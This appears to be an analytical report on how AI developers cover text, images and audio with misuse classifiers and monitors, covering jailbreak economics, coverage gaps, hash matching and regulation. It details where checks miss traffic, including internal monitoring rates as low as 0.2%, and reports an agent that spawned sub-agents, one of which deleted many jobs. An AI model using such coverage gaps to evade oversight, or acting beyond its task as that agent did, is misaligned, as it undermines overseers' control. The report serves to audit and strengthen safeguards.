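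Anthropic expects an attacker with basic scientific training to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on one question after another. It doesn't try to keep every isolated fact from users. For example, it says its safeguards aren't intended to block the chemical formula for sarin, although they often do.

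An attacker who needs many answers is much easier to catch than one who needs a single answer. If a classifier catches 60% of harmful questions and each attempt is independent, someone who needs one answer has a 40% chance of getting it on the first try. Someone who needs 30 answers has to make 75 attempts on average, and the classifier flags 45 of them, which gives the company plenty of chances to notice.

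In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) disputes the assumption, arguing that an attacker may be stuck at only one of the bottlenecks in developing a weapon, so a single exchange could provide substantial help. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that a model's poor strategic judgement makes this unlikely, but thezvi thinks this does not account for attackers who have a workable plan and lack one piece of technical knowledge.

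Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still assumes that dozens of questions are needed, but says the company is less confident in its safeguards if a short exchange is enough.

#### What this argument implies for images

Anthropic's reasoning can justify a classifier that occasionally misses a harmful question, but it is much harder to use it to justify leaving out a whole modality. A classifier that never receives images misses the harmful content in all of them, and the host model answers as well as it normally would. Anthropic is most concerned about attacks like this, which work across many questions without lowering the quality of the answers. In the example above, a person whose questions the classifier couldn't read would get an answer on all 30 attempts and never be flagged.

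Anthropic already treats outages similarly. If its output classifiers stop working and the model answers harmful questions as a result, the company considers this comparable to, and somewhat worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak is available.

Anthropic's classifiers also check the model's answers, which catches some of what an input check misses. For biological weapons, checking the answers may catch most of it, because the danger usually lies in detailed technical instructions.

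#### What Anthropic discloses about modalities

Anthropic's two May 2025 reports describe its classifiers as large language models that monitor inputs and outputs, but neither specifies which modalities they read. Anthropic knew that images could matter, since a footnote in the safeguards report cites research on images that defeat a model's safety training. The February 2026 report describes the classifiers in the same general terms.

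Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran its classifiers on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialist questions that uses images. The classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer for 72.3% of the questions. Anthropic hadn't expected them to block everything, because the test leaves out some clearly hazardous information.

This doesn't show that the classifiers examined the images, because they could have recognised the wording of a question or the content of an answer. Anthropic could check by rerunning the test with the images hidden from the classifiers. If the block rate stayed at 72.3%, the images would have contributed nothing.

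The answer matters because the host models are good at this kind of question. According to the February report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on the virology test, compared with 22.1% for human experts.

Anthropic has published details of which topics its newer safeguards cover. After consulting experts, it redrew the boundary of Claude Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests while still generally catching harmful and dual-use research, according to its post on the change. Fable 5.1 blocks the same kinds of risky exchange as Fable 5 but permits some searches for software vulnerabilities, according to its system card. A classifier can apply these boundaries only to the inputs it receives.

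According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The company also reports that the new models have better vision. A customer or regulator assessing the decision to offer Fable to everyone would therefore need to know whether its safeguards cover images as well as text.

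### Pointing to the other safeguards

OpenAI protects its models against cyber abuse by training them to refuse, running separate classifiers, and looking for abuse in stored traffic, according to its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release. With GPT-5.6, it also added classifiers that read the model's activations. A company with several layers of protection can argue that a gap in one matters less.

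The argument depends on evidence about each layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests using requests that combine text and images and that the model should refuse. Astra generally did better than its predecessor. Its score for hate fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

These tests measure whether the host model's own responses are safe. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations without separate safeguards so that they can't hide weaknesses in the model. This is a sound way to test the model, but the scores can't show whether a separate check would catch the images the model mishandles.

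According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses a model trained to reason about content rules to check all text and images that enter the image tool. The model blocks the request if it finds a violation. It also checks the finished picture before the user sees it. For the later GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, OpenAI lists classifiers for input images and an analysis of images and prompts together to detect malicious edits.

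The first of these claims is fairly easy to place in a coverage grid because it includes the modalities, the tool, the share of inputs and the point at which the check can block. It doesn't include how often the check is right. In tests by Yang, Wu and colleagues, an OpenAI image editor from 2025 refused only 22% of neutral edits to unsafe images, even though OpenAI had used image classifiers since the first GPT-4o image generator. The claim also covers only images that enter the image tool, so it doesn't apply to a photograph that a user uploads to ask a question about it.

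OpenAI monitors every request in which Astra uses tools outside the company for signs that the model is misbehaving, which it says takes a significant amount of computing. It introduced this monitoring for its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety policy. The monitoring covers the model's conduct rather than what users upload, but it shows that a developer will accept the expense of checking all traffic of a certain kind when it considers the risk serious enough. A company that says it can't afford to screen every image is therefore also making a judgement about how much the harm matters.

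### Reusing text moderation for speech

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o's voice features in 2024, it ran its existing text moderation over transcripts of the audio. This was practical because people asking for something harmful usually use the same words whether they type or speak. Reusing text moderation also lets a company apply the same rules and thresholds to text and speech, without having to collect and label thousands of harmful recordings.

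In its GPT-4o system card, OpenAI reported signs of weaker safety when the audio was poor, such as when it had background noise or echoes, and when the model was interrupted while speaking. OpenAI described this evidence as anecdotal, so it didn't show how large the effect was.

Noise can weaken two safeguards at once. In the earlier example, a host model and a text guard each stopped 80% of the harmful requests that reached them, so 40 of 1,000 got through. If the requests are spoken and a noisy room lowers both rates to 60%, the host answers 400 requests and the text guard, which checks the transcripts, catches 240 of them. The other 160 get through, four times as many as before, although each safeguard's rate fell by only a quarter.

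Transcripts also omit screams, cloned voices and other harms that Kang and colleagues designed AudioGuard to detect. A company that relies on a transcript should therefore claim to screen only spoken words.

Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still need messages that a server assembles partly from transcripts, even with the newer GPT-Live. This suggests that safety checks still rely at least partly on text, though it doesn't rule out additional checks on the audio itself.

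A company can test whether its text check works well enough on transcribed audio by submitting the same harmful requests typed, spoken clearly and spoken over noise. If the check catches 80% of the typed requests, 77% of the clear recordings and 55% of the noisy ones, transcription works well for clear speech but poorly over noise. The company would then have a reason to improve its speech recognition before buying a separate audio guard.

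### Matching known images and following the law

Many companies that check few other images still compare uploads with databases of known child sexual abuse material. To build these databases, people at child-protection organisations and technology companies confirm that an image is illegal and add its hash to a shared list.

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Services therefore often use a perceptual hash, which summarises a picture's visual pattern, so a resized copy gets nearly the same value as the original. The service doesn't have to store the illegal images, and it learns nothing about the content of an unmatched photograph.

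Hash matching takes so little computing that a company can't reasonably use cost as a reason to skip it. Computing a simple hash of a one-million-pixel photograph takes a few million operations, and comparing the hash with ten million entries one by one takes tens of millions more. The 12-billion-parameter guard in the daily-cost example needs about 49 trillion operations for the same photograph, roughly a million times as many.

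The law gives developers another, limited reason to screen. US law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. A company that never checks images will therefore have less to report than one that checks them all, and its lower count could make it look safer.

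Anthropic breaks down its reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026 in its transparency hub:

| Type of report | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Image matched a known hash | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier detected new material | 2,018 | 13% |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 | 1% |
| Not in a published category | 254 | 2% |
| Total | 15,079 | 100% |

Anthropic reported 2,018 cases because its classifier recognised material that wasn't on a hash list, about one for every six reports from hash matching. A company that relied on hashes alone would have missed those cases. Anthropic doesn't give the classifier's recall alongside these figures, so they don't show how much new material users uploaded. If the classifier caught half, for instance, there would have been about 4,000 cases.

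Anthropic says it runs these checks on its first-party services, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) gives the same scope for hash matching. Customers can also reach Claude through other companies' cloud services. Those companies may run their own checks, but customers can't tell from Anthropic's figures whether they do.

Anthropic takes a broader approach to weapons. According to its February risk report, it regularly sends the same test prompts to Claude on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and confirms that the biological classifiers block the same content on all three. A company's checks can therefore cover more products for some harms than for others.

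Hash matching also has no close equivalent for most other harms, because no shared list could contain every altered photograph of a private person or every scanned page of dangerous instructions. A company that decides what to screen for based on the law will cover the harms that lawmakers have singled out, and may leave others unchecked even when they are more common on its product.

### What codes and official guidance ask for

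Official documents mostly ask companies to choose safeguards that suit the risk and to write down their reasons. None of the three sets of rules and guidance described here tells companies to run a separate guard on every modality their models accept.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the modality and format of a model's inputs and outputs. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm.

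Developers can follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. Under the code, safeguards should withstand deliberate attack, and monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs is one example of such a safeguard. Effort should also be proportionate to risk. Companies that sign the code must write a report on each model that describes its safeguards and their limitations.

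A regulator could find a missing check by comparing the document that lists the inputs a model accepts with the one that describes its safeguards. If the first lists text, images and audio, and the second describes a filter without naming its inputs, the regulator would know to ask which of the three the filter screens.

The code's main weakness for this purpose is its focus on very large harms. Signatories always have to consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Many harms from images, such as an altered photograph of a classmate, affect one person at a time. A developer could meet all the code's requirements on weapons and still have no check for images like that.

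#### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sets out five steps for developers in *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they should withstand. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why all this is enough.

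Anthropic's May 2025 report has much the same structure. The method is useful because each step sets requirements for the next. For example, if a developer states that its safeguards should stop a persistent novice from getting help with a biological weapon, and the novice can send photographs, tests that use only typed questions are incomplete evidence that the safeguards work.

However, the developer chooses the requirement. A developer that only requires harmful typed requests to be blocked can meet its own standard without considering images. A reviewer should therefore compare the requirement with the kinds of input the product accepts before looking at the test results.

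#### The United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) advises them to start by measuring the most significant risks and to document any that they won't or can't measure. It also advises them to document the risks that remain after they have taken precautions.

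This is the most direct support for recording gaps in coverage. It allows a company to leave audio unmeasured for a time, provided the company records that decision. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI also suggests filters that flag problematic inputs and outputs, and the content to block includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Both are usually pictures or video, so a text filter would be a poor way to follow that suggestion.

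The guidance is voluntary, so NIST does not penalize companies that ignore it. Like the EU code, it relies on proportionality without setting numbers. Two companies could accept the same principle and the same estimate of harm but reach opposite decisions because one values preventing a case at $500 and the other at $5,000. NIST and the EU could make the documents more useful by asking companies to publish that figure, or at least the estimates behind it.

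### When actual coverage falls short

A company can have a good reason for its intended coverage and still be wrong about which traffic it actually screens. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with those safeguards, until April 2026.

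About 50,000 people used the platforms during that time, producing around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the users, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' procedures wouldn't have stopped someone seeking help with a weapon.

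The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Nobody reviewing flagged conversations could have noticed the problem, because the platforms produced no flags.

#### How the gap escaped notice

Anthropic had procedures for finding gaps of this kind. In May 2025 it planned to keep an inventory of its models across products and to test whether its safeguards worked consistently. By February 2026 it was running the regular comparison between its own platform and the two cloud services. But such tests cover only the platforms a company thinks to include, and Anthropic hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

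The omission was large compared with the exemptions Anthropic knew about. The February report describes a life sciences company that could exempt up to 10,000 people from the classifiers, along with a few hundred other users and a separate product for people with US security clearances. Anthropic had examined the reasons for those exemptions. About five times as many people as the life sciences company could exempt were using models without the classifiers because of the omission, not because anyone had decided to exempt them.

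Counting completed checks could have revealed this problem much earlier. If a platform handles ten million exchanges in a month and its classifiers record no checks, something is wrong, whatever the exchanges contain. Counting only flags would not be enough, since an absence of flags could also mean that everyone behaved well.

#### What Anthropic found afterwards

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on the platforms during the gap. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors assigned to test the model with harmful requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have both good and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

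Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning, like Anthropic's choice of safeguards, assumes that a would-be attacker needs sustained help. The short conversations are less reassuring if thezvi's doubts about that assumption are right.

The result also depends on how many harmful messages Claude Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't mark would help estimate this number, as it would for the inputs that a cascade's first stage discards.

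Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The discovery also made the company think it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about. In thezvi's view, this is the right worry. If somebody claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi would suspect they had found a route with no classifiers as readily as he would suspect they had evaded the classifiers in place.

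The gap concerned a platform, and none of the accounts suggests that images or audio were involved. But the same kind of mistake could easily happen with a new modality. A developer might add voice messages to a product and connect them to the host model but forget to connect them to the guard. The count described above would also catch this mistake if the developer kept separate totals for each modality.

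#### Monitoring rates inside Anthropic

The August report also contains an unusually detailed statement of partial coverage. Anthropic checks stored records of how its own staff and systems use its models, looking for misbehaviour by the models. As ai.rud.is reports, the share it checks depends on the type of traffic:

| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---:|
| Output from common agent software, when the model reasons at length | All |
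| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other lengthy reasoning that includes tool use | 5% |
| Other traffic that includes tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Readers learn much more from these figures than from a statement that Anthropic monitors internal use. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misbehaving models all occurred in the traffic where it checked 0.2% of exchanges. At that rate, if a model took 50 harmful actions in separate exchanges, Anthropic would have about a 10% chance of checking at least one of them.

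Some internal use wasn't in the table. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the deletions. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without records.

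### What a checkable claim contains

Customers, auditors or regulators can test a claim only if it describes one cell of the coverage grid at a time. The table gives an invented example.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Modality, and what the check reads | Uploaded photographs, examined as pixels together with the typed message |
| Harm categories | Child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent, weapons |
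| Products and routes | The chat app in all regions |
| Share checked | 98.6% of photographs in June; 1.1% timed out and 0.3% were too large |
| Timing | Before the user sees any of the answer |
| What happens when a check fails | The request goes ahead, and a slower check examines the stored photograph within a day |
| Accuracy | Recall of 71% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, on 5,000 labelled photographs from the app |
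| Exemptions | 1,200 users at nine approved organisations |
| Known gaps and reasons | No check on screenshots taken by agents; the company expects to add one in October |
| Evidence | Daily test images on every route, and an outside review in March |

A recall of 71% means little unless the reader knows where the test photographs came from. A single average could also hide that a guard finds almost all nudity but almost no weapons, so the company should give separate figures for each category if it has enough examples.

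When a company discloses what it doesn't screen, it should also explain why. A customer who learns only that the company doesn't check agent screenshots knows to be careful. If the company adds that it examined 20,000 stored screenshots and found two harmful ones, the customer can judge whether the decision was sensible, and can object if the company decided before it gave agents access to the open web.

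Customers could test part of such a claim themselves if the provider published a harmless image that its check always flags. Antivirus companies have for decades offered a similar test, a harmless file that their products treat as a virus. A customer could upload the image through each route their application uses, including a scanned PDF or an agent's screenshot, and learn within minutes which routes the check covers. This would confirm that the check runs, but not that it recognises harmful content.

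#### How much to make public

Publishing every gap would also help people who want to misuse the product. Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring from the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of search results and the data used to train future models. A company that doesn't check audio has a similar reason not to disclose that.

This is a good argument for withholding some details for a while, but secrecy also protects a company from criticism. A company could reasonably publish what its checks cover, how accurate they are and how many users are exempt, and give the list of gaps to customers under a confidentiality agreement and to outside reviewers. The public version should state that something has been withheld, so that readers don't assume it is complete.

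Outside reviewers can find problems that a company misses. In early 2026, a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic's policy has since April 2026 allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an external review of the company's risk reports. The Next Web noted that the trust had not yet requested one when the August report came out.
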